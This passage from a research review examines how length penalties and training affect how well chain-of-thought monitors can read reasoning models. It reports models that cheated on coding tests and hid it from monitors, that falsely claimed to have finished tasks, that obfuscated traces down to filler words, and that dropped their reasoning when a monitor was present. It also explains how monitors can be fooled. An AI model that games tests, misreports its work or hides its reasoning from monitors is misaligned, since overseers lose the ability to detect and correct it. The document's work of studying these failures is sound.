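On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, all three penalised models also refused curtly more often and gave reasons for refusing less often. The share of requests they complied with changed little.

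### Restoring what compression removes

Anwar and colleagues looked for missing reasoning instead of undisclosed hints. Their length penalty made GPT-OSS-120B leave out more of the reasoning behind its answers, although a judge could still read the text easily. More than half of the drop in the combined coverage and legibility score came in the first 100 of the 200 training steps, so a developer who stopped early to protect accuracy would still have lost much of the content.

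They also measured how much the remaining text affected the answer. They sampled continuations from longer and longer portions of each trace and looked for passages that changed the probability of its final answer by more than 10 percentage points. On GPQA-Diamond, 41.9% of traces had at least one such passage before compression, and 37.4% did afterwards. The confidence intervals overlap so much that there may have been no real change. If fewer traces did contain such a passage, the decrease was proportionally much smaller than the reduction in trace length.

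Compression may also have given the model more control over its trace. The original model obeyed instructions about how to write its trace, such as a ban on certain words, 3.2% of the time, compared with 9.1% for the compressed model. A short trace has fewer chances to break a rule, but the compressed model's rate was still 6.1% after Anwar and colleagues adjusted for length. The adjustment relies on an average trend from other models, so the difference is uncertain. If it's real, it matters for monitoring, because a model with more control over its trace is better able to keep things out of it.

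To restore the lost content, Anwar and colleagues used the reward for informative traces described earlier. Each trace in a group for the same prompt earns

reward = log(P(answer | its own trace) / average P(answer | each trace in the group)) / answer length

Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of three other traces. The average is 0.35, so the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. A vague trace earns 0 if it makes its answer no more likely than the other traces do. The method caps the highest rewards in each group so that training concentrates on the least informative traces.

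The 56% recovery on GPQA-Diamond mentioned earlier was under the looser of the two limits on other changes to the model. The recovery was 61% when counting only the worst of four traces for each question. Accuracy also improved a little. On competition maths, the model regained about 5 of the 19 percentage points it had lost to compression. The share of GPQA-Diamond traces with a passage that affected the answer returned to 41.9%, although the intervals overlap here as well.

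The reward wouldn't necessarily make the model admit to using a hint again. If the professor's remark leads the model to answer C on every attempt, no trace makes C more likely than the others do, so the reward is 0 whether or not the trace mentions the professor. Traces are rewarded for adding information that isn't in the prompt, and the hint is already there.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) shows that monitoring can work only if the trace carries some information about the output, and that even then the monitor may fail to extract it.

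Rewarding informative traces can also change what the model does. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues started with a coding model that had learned to cheat on tests and hide it from a monitor. Training with their reward cut the share of solutions that cheated from 86% to 27%, and raised the share of cheats the monitor caught from 1.4% to 37%. They then had the original model write code from the new traces. It solved almost as many tasks as the retrained model, so most of the improvement came from a change in what the traces proposed. A monitoring score can therefore improve because the model behaves differently, as well as because it discloses more about the same behaviour.

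Other researchers reward the monitor's success more directly. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tested three methods: training on selected examples of the model's own output, reinforcement learning with a reward based on monitoring, and a form of self-imitation that uses fresh attempts during training. Monitorability generally improved under two scores, but the size of the improvement varied with the method, the model and the monitor. The two scores could also lead to different conclusions on individual tasks, much as the two scoring rules did in the hint tests.

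### What the disagreement allows one to say about small models

| Study | Models | What counted | Effect of more pressure to be brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette | R1 imitations, 1.5B and 7B | Trace contains hint keywords | Fell |
| Study reported by NeuronFeed | Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B | Trace mentions the hint | Fell by 7 to 35 points |
| Two-week follow-up | Qwen3-4B, Nemotron-Nano-8B, 7B R1 imitation | Trace gives the hint as a reason | Rose |
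| *Monitorability as a Free Gift* | 1.5B R1 imitation | Monitor detects the influence | Rose with a lower cap |

The fall in mentions is fairly well supported. It appears in two separate studies, and the researchers who dispute its meaning reproduced it. The evidence that small models become less faithful is much weaker, because the effect reversed for the same models under a stricter rule. The rise in admitted reliance comes from one short project and has no good explanation yet, so it needs replication too.

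Rescoring existing traces would be an easy way to learn more. The two researchers have published their hint-test traces with the judge's verdicts, so others can check whether a different judge agrees. Applying the stricter rule to the Qwen3-14B traces would show whether the rise extends to a larger model, or whether those traces did lose admissions along with passing mentions.

None of these results depends on the model drifting into a dialect. The hint tests check for English words or a reason stated in English, and a length penalty changed the results in models whose traces people could still read. A developer could therefore prevent all drift in language and still lose information that a monitor needs.

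The rise in faithfulness must also stop at some point, since a model that writes an empty trace discloses nothing. The follow-up's most compressed model still used about 15% of the original number of tokens, and the researchers struggled to go lower without damaging its abilities. Larger models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so their faithfulness may stop rising sooner. The loss of disclosure in GPT-5.6 Sol's shorter traces, described earlier, would fit that pattern if a length penalty caused the loss.

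## What evaluations would need to show

The two hint-test studies disagreed partly because they scored the same kind of trace by different rules. Measures of language have a similar weakness, because each can change for reasons unrelated to a dialect. A good evaluation of whether length penalties cause the drift would compare models that differ only in the penalty, using several measures with different errors.

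### How each instrument can mislead

Language models are the cheapest judges of readability, but they may lower scores for the wrong reasons. GPT-4o marked QwQ's traces down for Chinese text and hesitation, and the SPAR team's judge could deduct points for terseness alone. A judge may also follow a related model's writing more easily. *Monitoring Monitorability* uses only OpenAI models as monitors and acknowledges that shared grammar or quirks may have inflated the scores of OpenAI models.

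Researchers can check a judge by altering ordinary traces in known ways. Shuffling the words in each sentence should lower the legibility score sharply. Removing a final re-check of the answer should hardly change the score, and if the score changes much, the judge is partly measuring length. People should also read a random sample of the traces, since a language model may understand clipped notes that a person can't.

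Word frequencies don't depend on a judge's taste, but the counts for o3 showed that they need a better baseline than web text, such as an earlier checkpoint or a matched training run. They also don't detect familiar words used in new senses.

Deleting the odd text can lower accuracy just because the edited trace looks unfamiliar, as in the test on QwQ. Deleting the same amount of ordinary text from the same traces would indicate how large that effect is.

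A paraphrase is a better test of private meanings, but it can mislead in two ways. A paraphraser that misunderstands "aggregator" will write a false sentence, and the resulting errors will look like proof of a private code. A very capable paraphraser may notice a missing step and supply it, which makes the original look more complete than it was. The results also depend on the subject. Anthropic's paraphrase test on Claude Mythos Preview used maths problems, where most terms have fixed meanings, whereas the clearest shifts in o3's vocabulary concerned oversight and grading.

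Retraining a model on traces with the odd text removed would deal with the problem of unfamiliar input. Jose planned this experiment but never ran it. Even if accuracy recovered, that wouldn't prove the text was useless before, because the retraining may have taught the model another way to reach the answer, perhaps by doing the step inside its layers. Retraining a second copy for just as long on the untouched traces would show how much the extra training helps by itself.

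Researchers can also ask a second model to restate a trace in full, plain sentences. This is especially useful for testing compression, because it gives a token count for the same content in ordinary English. But the second model may solve the problem itself and report its own reasoning. A simple way to check is to plant an error in the trace, such as 7 × 8 = 54. If the restatement gives 56, the second model is correcting the trace instead of reporting it.

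### Counts, rates and matched passages

Suppose a model uses 20 unusual words in a 2,000-token trace before training with a length penalty and 12 in a 600-token trace afterwards. The count has fallen by 40%, but the rate has doubled, from 10 to 20 per 1,000 tokens. Someone who looked only at the count would conclude that the penalty had made the model's language more ordinary.

But the rate could have doubled without the penalty making the language any stranger. The original trace might have contained 600 tokens of working with 12 odd words, followed by 1,400 tokens of checks with the other 8. If the penalty removed only the checks, the rate would double even though the model wrote its working exactly as before.

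Researchers need to compare passages that serve the same purpose, such as the lines that set up an equation or choose which file to edit. They should also report how many traces contain any odd words, because a single trace that repeats them in a long loop can raise the average rate for the whole set.

### OpenAI's three kinds of test

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) presents a suite of 13 evaluations covering 24 environments, according to the company's summary, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). The researchers pick a property they can check in some other way and test whether a monitor can detect it. They don't try to establish whether a trace is a true record of the model's computation.

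The first kind, an intervention test, builds on the hint test. Researchers run the model with and without an added piece of information, such as a patient's own guess at the diagnosis, and the monitor has to classify whether the information influenced the answer. They tell the monitor in both cases that the model received the information, so the monitor can't score well just by detecting which prompt was used.

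Models sometimes choose the hinted answer by chance, which distorted the simple faithfulness score described in the previous section. *Monitoring Monitorability* handles this by calculating the smallest share of hinted answers that the hint must have caused:

minimum share = (rate with hint − rate without hint) / rate with hint

In the paper's example, a model without the hint guesses among four options, so it picks the hinted one 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks the hinted option 85% of the time. The minimum share is the increase divided by the new rate, 0.60/0.85, or about 71%. A monitor that flags at least 71% of the hinted answers scores 1 for detection, and one that flags 50% scores 0.50/0.706, or about 0.71.

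This rule is lenient. The hint caused 0.80/0.85 of the hinted answers, or about 94%, so a monitor could miss a quarter of those cases and still get a perfect score. A model could also become considerably less open about using hints before the score changed. The problem shrinks when the model rarely gives the target answer by chance, so the researchers recommend open-ended questions over multiple choice.

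Process tests, the second kind, use problems that can be solved in only a few ways. Experts list every valid route in advance, and the monitor has to find evidence of at least one of them in the trace of a correct answer. One physics problem asks for the speed of a muon (a short-lived particle), given its average lifetime and the distance it travels. The experts listed three routes, one of which uses the Lorentz factor from special relativity. If a model gets the speed right and its trace contains none of the three, it has probably done an important step without writing it down. These tests are well suited to finding steps that a length penalty has removed, though an expert can overlook a valid route.

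In outcome-property tests, researchers can tell what the model did from the result. If a coding task is impossible and the model's program passes the tests anyway, the model must have cheated. The monitor has to detect the cheating from the trace, the actions or both.

### Why the score multiplies two rates

The monitor's basic score is the share of real cases it flags (the true positive rate) times the share of other cases it doesn't flag (the true negative rate). *Monitorability as a Free Gift* also used this product. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25.

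The researchers chose this score because models differ in how often they misbehave. F1, a common alternative, combines the share of real cases caught with the share of flags that are right. Suppose a monitor correctly classifies 99% of cases that involve cheating and 99% of those that don't. If half the cases involve cheating, its F1 is 0.99. If only one in 1,000 does, most of its flags are false alarms and its F1 drops to about 0.17, even though its accuracy on each kind of case hasn't changed. The researchers' score is 0.98 in both situations. This makes it better suited to comparing training runs, because a length penalty may change how often a model cheats as well as what it writes about cheating.

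In intervention tests, the researchers multiply the adjusted detection rate by the geometric mean of two true negative rates, one measured with the hint and one without. If the detection rate is 0.71 and the true negative rates are 0.9 and 0.8, the score is about 0.60. For process tests, they use the detection rate alone, because a model can use a valid method and still get a wrong answer through an arithmetic error.

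### What the tests found

Monitors given only the traces did much better than monitors given only actions and final answers. Most models were fairly easy to monitor, but the monitors still missed some behaviour, especially where it needed little reasoning. In one set of tests, the model's tools didn't work and it could claim to have finished the task anyway. Such a lie takes no planning, and some traces didn't show it.

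The comparison of models shows how far monitorability can differ from legibility. On the tests that needed no tools, o3 offered about the same balance between monitorability and trace length as Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model, even though its vocabulary is odd and their traces are more ordinary. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest monitorability of the models tested, despite its generally clean prose. OpenAI's choice of monitors may have helped o3, but it is unlikely to have made Claude's English harder to read.

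The researchers argue that their suite covers strange language indirectly, because odd text that hides a relevant fact should lower the score. That approach is reasonable for monitoring, but the suite can't test whether length penalties cause the drift, since a model could develop a dialect that monitors happen to understand and its score would stay the same.

In the o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max training runs, average scores rose at the start and then mostly held steady, although GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a considerable drop partway through. Scores tended to rise and fall with the number of reasoning tokens. The researchers still expect, in principle, that a length penalty would teach a model to compress its trace and leave out whatever it doesn't need for the answer, because human language is not as compact as it could be. But they didn't vary the penalty, so the two runs can't test that expectation.

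One drop in o3's scores was probably an artifact. In a test where the model had a reason to hide its knowledge, the intervention gradually stopped changing the model's behaviour, so the score came to depend mostly on noise. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, later released most of the datasets, the scoring code, and a filter that makes the estimates more robust to such cases. Outside researchers can now run many of the same tests on models they train.

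The suite did detect deliberate obfuscation. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini with a reward for traces that made its later actions hard to predict. Its monitorability dropped sharply, at first mainly because the traces became much shorter. During this period, monitorability per token rose even as the total fell. Trace length later levelled off, but monitorability kept falling as some traces shrank to single filler words such as "Weasel". The researchers think a hidden code is unlikely but can't fully rule it out.

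They trained another model to avoid mentioning three specific topics, including cheating on tests. Its score fell slightly on only one of the 13 evaluations, perhaps because those topics seldom came up in training. Researchers who ran only one or two of those evaluations could easily have missed the drop.

OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can come close to a larger model's results and be easier to monitor, though it needs more computation. Monitors also did better when the researchers asked the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", especially if the monitor could read the reasoning trace behind the reply and not only the reply.

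A fall in any of these scores does little to identify its cause. Anwar and colleagues separately reduced monitorability by applying a length penalty, training against a monitor, and training on model-written documents. Their method for making traces more informative improved monitorability in all three cases. An evaluator would need to know how the models had been trained to tell which loss came from the length penalty.

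### Legibility and coverage

Google DeepMind's measure, from the 2025 paper by Emmons and colleagues, scores legibility and coverage separately, so it is better suited to distinguishing dense writing from missing content. It needs no hints or special problems, so a developer can apply it to any set of traces.

Researchers testing the length-penalty explanation should keep legibility and coverage scores separate. Suppose one trace is perfectly clear but leaves out important steps, and scores 4 for legibility and 2 for coverage. Another includes every step but in a shorthand that is hard to follow, and scores 2 for legibility and 4 for coverage. The combined score that Anwar and colleagues used, the geometric mean, is about 2.83 for both, although only the second trace looks like a compressed dialect.

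Coverage scores can be too high, because a judge may not notice that a step is missing if it finds the step obvious. OpenAI's process tests are stricter, since experts decide beforehand which steps to look for. Neither test establishes that a trace is faithful. In the diagnosis experiment by Bürger and colleagues, a trace could contain a complete medical argument for the right answer without mentioning that the patient's sex had influenced that answer.

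### Controllability and no-trace capability

A trace can also become less useful because the model needs it less or can change it at will. No-trace capability is how well a model solves problems when it has to answer without writing any reasoning first. A model with strong no-trace capability can plan without writing the plan down. Controllability is a model's ability to control its trace in ways that reduce monitorability. A highly controllable model might write its plan so that a monitor doesn't recognise it.

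Researchers can't easily observe a model hiding its reasoning for its own purposes, so they measure how well models control their reasoning traces when instructed to. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that each pair a test question with a rule for the trace, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a word central to the problem. The score is the share of traces that follow the rule.

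The current frontier models that OpenAI tested scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a wider range from the accompanying paper, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 36.1%. It also reports that the models followed such rules far better in their final answers. GPT-5.2 broke a ban on the word "XOR", noted the mistake, and then used the word four more times.

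Trace length affects these scores because a longer trace gives a model more chances to break a rule. If a model breaks a rule at random about once every 1,000 tokens, it would complete a 250-token trace without a mistake about 78% of the time, but a 1,000-token trace only about 37% of the time. A length penalty could therefore raise a model's controllability score without giving it more control over each sentence. Comparisons should use traces of similar length, as Anwar and colleagues tried to do when they adjusted their compressed model's score.

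OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines what changes the two properties. It reports that no-trace reasoning improves as base models get better at predicting text, and also with some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can both increase controllability. The researchers call the two properties imperfect proxies but expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent.

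The finding about reinforcement learning is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier work, in which the controllability of a 7-billion-parameter model fell by more than a factor of ten as it trained on maths. Perhaps the kind of training matters, since maths problems don't reward a model for following rules about wording, whereas the broader training of a commercial model may well do so. In any case, knowing only that a model had more reinforcement learning isn't enough to predict whether its controllability will rise or fall.

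OpenAI uses perplexity to measure how well base models predict text, with lower values meaning better predictions. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a log perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. If the November study is right, this improvement should have made written reasoning less necessary whether or not OpenAI penalised length.

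Controllability is also only an indirect sign of danger. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the November tests, models with more control over their traces were no better at evading monitors.

### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on two measures. OpenAI states in the system card that Astra is less monitorable and better able to control its own trace. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives the card's figures for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions about its trace 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and Astra 60.9%. Because all three figures cover the same range of lengths, shorter traces can't explain most of the increase.

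Length doesn't fully explain the fall in monitorability either. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths". By contrast, comparing Scruples traces of similar length removed much of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

Astra sometimes cut its reasoning short when it learned that a monitor was present. Financial Express reports that some of Astra's successful simulated attacks, at the highest reasoning settings, contained no reasoning tokens and consisted only of tool calls. Those runs had no reasoning text to check for strange vocabulary or score for legibility.

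A model can therefore stop writing down its reasoning without developing a dialect. It can also omit only part of its reasoning from a trace that looks ordinary. For example, a coding agent might settle on a way to cheat in its internal computation, then write "Update the config, then run the tests." Word counts and readability scores would not detect this. Clear English does not show that monitoring still works, and monitorability can fall without a dialect.

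OpenAI says that most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, and that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. Astra was also less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. These are reasons to worry less about Astra's behaviour, but monitors still lack the information they lost.

The cause of the decline is uncertain. Gizmodo reports that Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, attributed it to greater intelligence and not to changes in architecture. He also worked on the November study, which found that some changes in architecture improve no-trace reasoning in general. Both statements could be true if Astra's own architecture had only a small effect. The trend has continued in at least some respects. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying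 that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests.

### A direct test of the length-penalty explanation

To isolate the effect of the length penalty, researchers would train several copies of one model from the same checkpoint. Every run would use the same problems, sampling settings, number of training steps and maximum response length. The maximum would have to be high enough that few responses reached it, since a tight limit also rewards brevity. One group of runs would have no length penalty, and the others would have penalties of increasing strength, such as α = 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 in Arora and Zanette's formula.

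The penalty should be one-sided, because a two-sided budget can reward padding. The training algorithm should not divide rewards by their spread within each group. That division can cancel α, and researchers might then wrongly conclude that the penalty's strength doesn't matter.

A run without a penalty is not quite a fair control by itself, because a penalised model also gets updates from problems it always solves, and those extra updates could cause some of its drift. A second control could calculate the same length scores but shuffle them among the correct rollouts for each problem. That model would get updates of similar size without being consistently rewarded for short rollouts.

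Each setting needs several runs with different random seeds, because the seed alone can change the outcome completely, as the unpenalised runs in the grammar experiment by Clark and colleagues showed. Collecting 10,000 traces from each run would not make up for having too few runs, because all the traces from one run share the same training history. Five settings and the shuffled control, with five seeds each, would take 30 runs.

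The runs should be long and use hard tasks where private names would save the most tokens, such as software projects that take hours. Researchers should save checkpoints throughout, particularly just before accuracy starts to fall.

The explanation predicts four results, and it needs all of them.

Evaluations would first need to show that drift grows with the length penalty. In matched passages, stronger penalties should lead to more clipped grammar, more unusual words or more words used in new senses, and the increase should be clear across seeds. The evidence would be especially convincing if the language moved back towards ordinary English after researchers removed the penalty.

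The same kind of drift must also be absent, or much weaker, in both controls. If the runs without a penalty drifted just as much, outcome-based training would be enough to explain the drift. If only the shuffled control drifted as much as the penalised runs, the extra updates would be the more likely cause.

The new language must save tokens for the same content, which researchers can check by restating traces from both groups in plain English. Suppose the control's traces average 1,500 tokens and their restatements 1,550, while the penalised model's traces average 600 and their restatements 900. The penalised traces are 900 tokens shorter. Leaving content out accounts for 650 of those tokens, the difference between the restatements, and writing the remaining content more densely accounts for the other 250. A penalty that saved tokens only by cutting content would not have changed the model's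 language.

Finally, evaluations would need to show that the model uses the odd text to reach its answers. If it does, replacing that text with filler of the same length should lower accuracy more than replacing a similar amount of useless text does. Researchers could also test the model with the plain-English restatement in place of the original. If the model does just as well, the content matters but ordinary words can express it, as we would expect if the odd text were simple shorthand. If accuracy drops even after brief retraining on restated traces, the original wording probably contained something that the second model failed to capture in its restatement.

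At each checkpoint of every run, researchers should also test how well the model performs without a reasoning trace. A length penalty may teach a model to do more work inside its layers, which would shorten its traces and make the remaining text less important. Without these tests, researchers could mistake that change for compression.

A developer that couldn't do 30 runs could try a smaller version. It could take a late checkpoint from a model already trained with a penalty and continue training two sets of copies, one with the penalty and one without. This could show whether the penalty was sustaining the model's dialect, but not how the dialect first arose, because both sets would start with it.

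### Faithfulness needs its own comparison

Even a clear result about language would not show whether the length penalty makes traces less faithful. To test that, evaluations would need to compare traces of similar length from cases where the hint had a similar influence on the answer.

Matching the hint's influence matters because a penalty can change how often a model follows hints. Suppose the control and the penalised model both choose the hinted answer 10% of the time without a hint. With the hint, the control chooses it 70% of the time and the penalised model 40%. By OpenAI's formula, the hint caused at least 86% of the control's hinted answers and at least 75% of the penalised model's. If each model admits relying on the hint in half of its hinted answers, the two look equally faithful. But the control's admissions equal 58% of the minimum number of answers the hint must have caused,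 compared with 67% for the penalised model. The simplest remedy is to compare the models only on questions where the hint moved their answers by about the same amount.

Researchers need to match traces by length within each question, so that they don't compare one model's easy questions with the other's hard ones. Collecting many attempts at each question would make this possible. They should also report mentions of the hint separately from admissions of relying on it, since the existing studies reached opposite conclusions depending on which they counted.

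A matched comparison shows whether the model's traces reveal less at a given length. The unmatched result is still worth reporting because monitors in use have to work with the shorter traces, and they lose the information even if most of the loss comes from length.

### What existing studies have covered

| Requirement | Closest existing work | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Same starting model, with no penalty and several strengths | Arora and Zanette; the two-week follow-up | About 100 steps of training, on maths |
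| Several seeds | Clark and colleagues | One-sentence outputs with no reasoning |
| Long runs on hard tasks | OpenAI's tracking of o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Any variation in the penalty |
| Language changes under the penalty and absent from controls | Clark and colleagues; the compression study with a "telegraphic" phase | A matched, unpenalised run for the reasoning model |
| Tokens saved for the same content | Clark and colleagues; the short token count for DeepSeek-V3.2 | A count over whole reasoning traces |
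| Odd text is load-bearing | The cutting test on QwQ; Anthropic's paraphrases | Text known to come from a length penalty |
| Faithfulness at matched length and influence | The two-week follow-up, for length | Matching by question and by influence |

Clark and colleagues come closest to establishing cause, but not in a reasoning model. The compression study with the telegraphic phase reports the most relevant change in a reasoning model's language. Its evidence would be much stronger if it included a comparison run without the length penalty and tested whether full sentences worked equally well.

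No study has yet combined all these conditions in one set of runs. Researchers outside the large companies could do so with open models of moderate size, but the result might not hold for much larger models trained for far longer.

### What developers would have to disclose

For existing commercial models, the most useful disclosure would be the reward. Outsiders need the formula for any length penalty, its weight, the stage at which the developer used it, and whether it counted tokens in the trace alone or in the whole response. They also need the limit on response length and whether the algorithm divides by the spread of each group's scores. DeepSeek's report on V3.2 gives only some of these details.

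A developer should also say which earlier models wrote the examples used in midtraining, whether those models were trained with a length penalty, and whether any grader read the traces. It should release randomly chosen traces from fixed points in training, including some from before reinforcement learning began. A few hundred from each point would be more informative than a larger collection of striking excerpts.

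Developers will worry about giving competitors useful details. OpenAI had the same concern about its perplexity figures but published them because it considered shared safety measures more urgent. A length penalty's formula probably reveals less about a company's overall progress than those figures do. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to weigh how training decisions affect monitorability, and outsiders can't check whether they do without knowing what those decisions were.

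Independent assessors could examine material that a company won't publish. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will get access to selected training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions during training. Among other things, it will assess whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert OpenAI's safeguards.

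Apollo plans to publish two reports, one of them on training incentives. OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. With that access, assessors could compare the language of traces from before and after OpenAI introduced any length penalty. To separate the penalty's effect from the effects of other changes made at the same time, they would still need OpenAI to train a matched copy of the model without the penalty.
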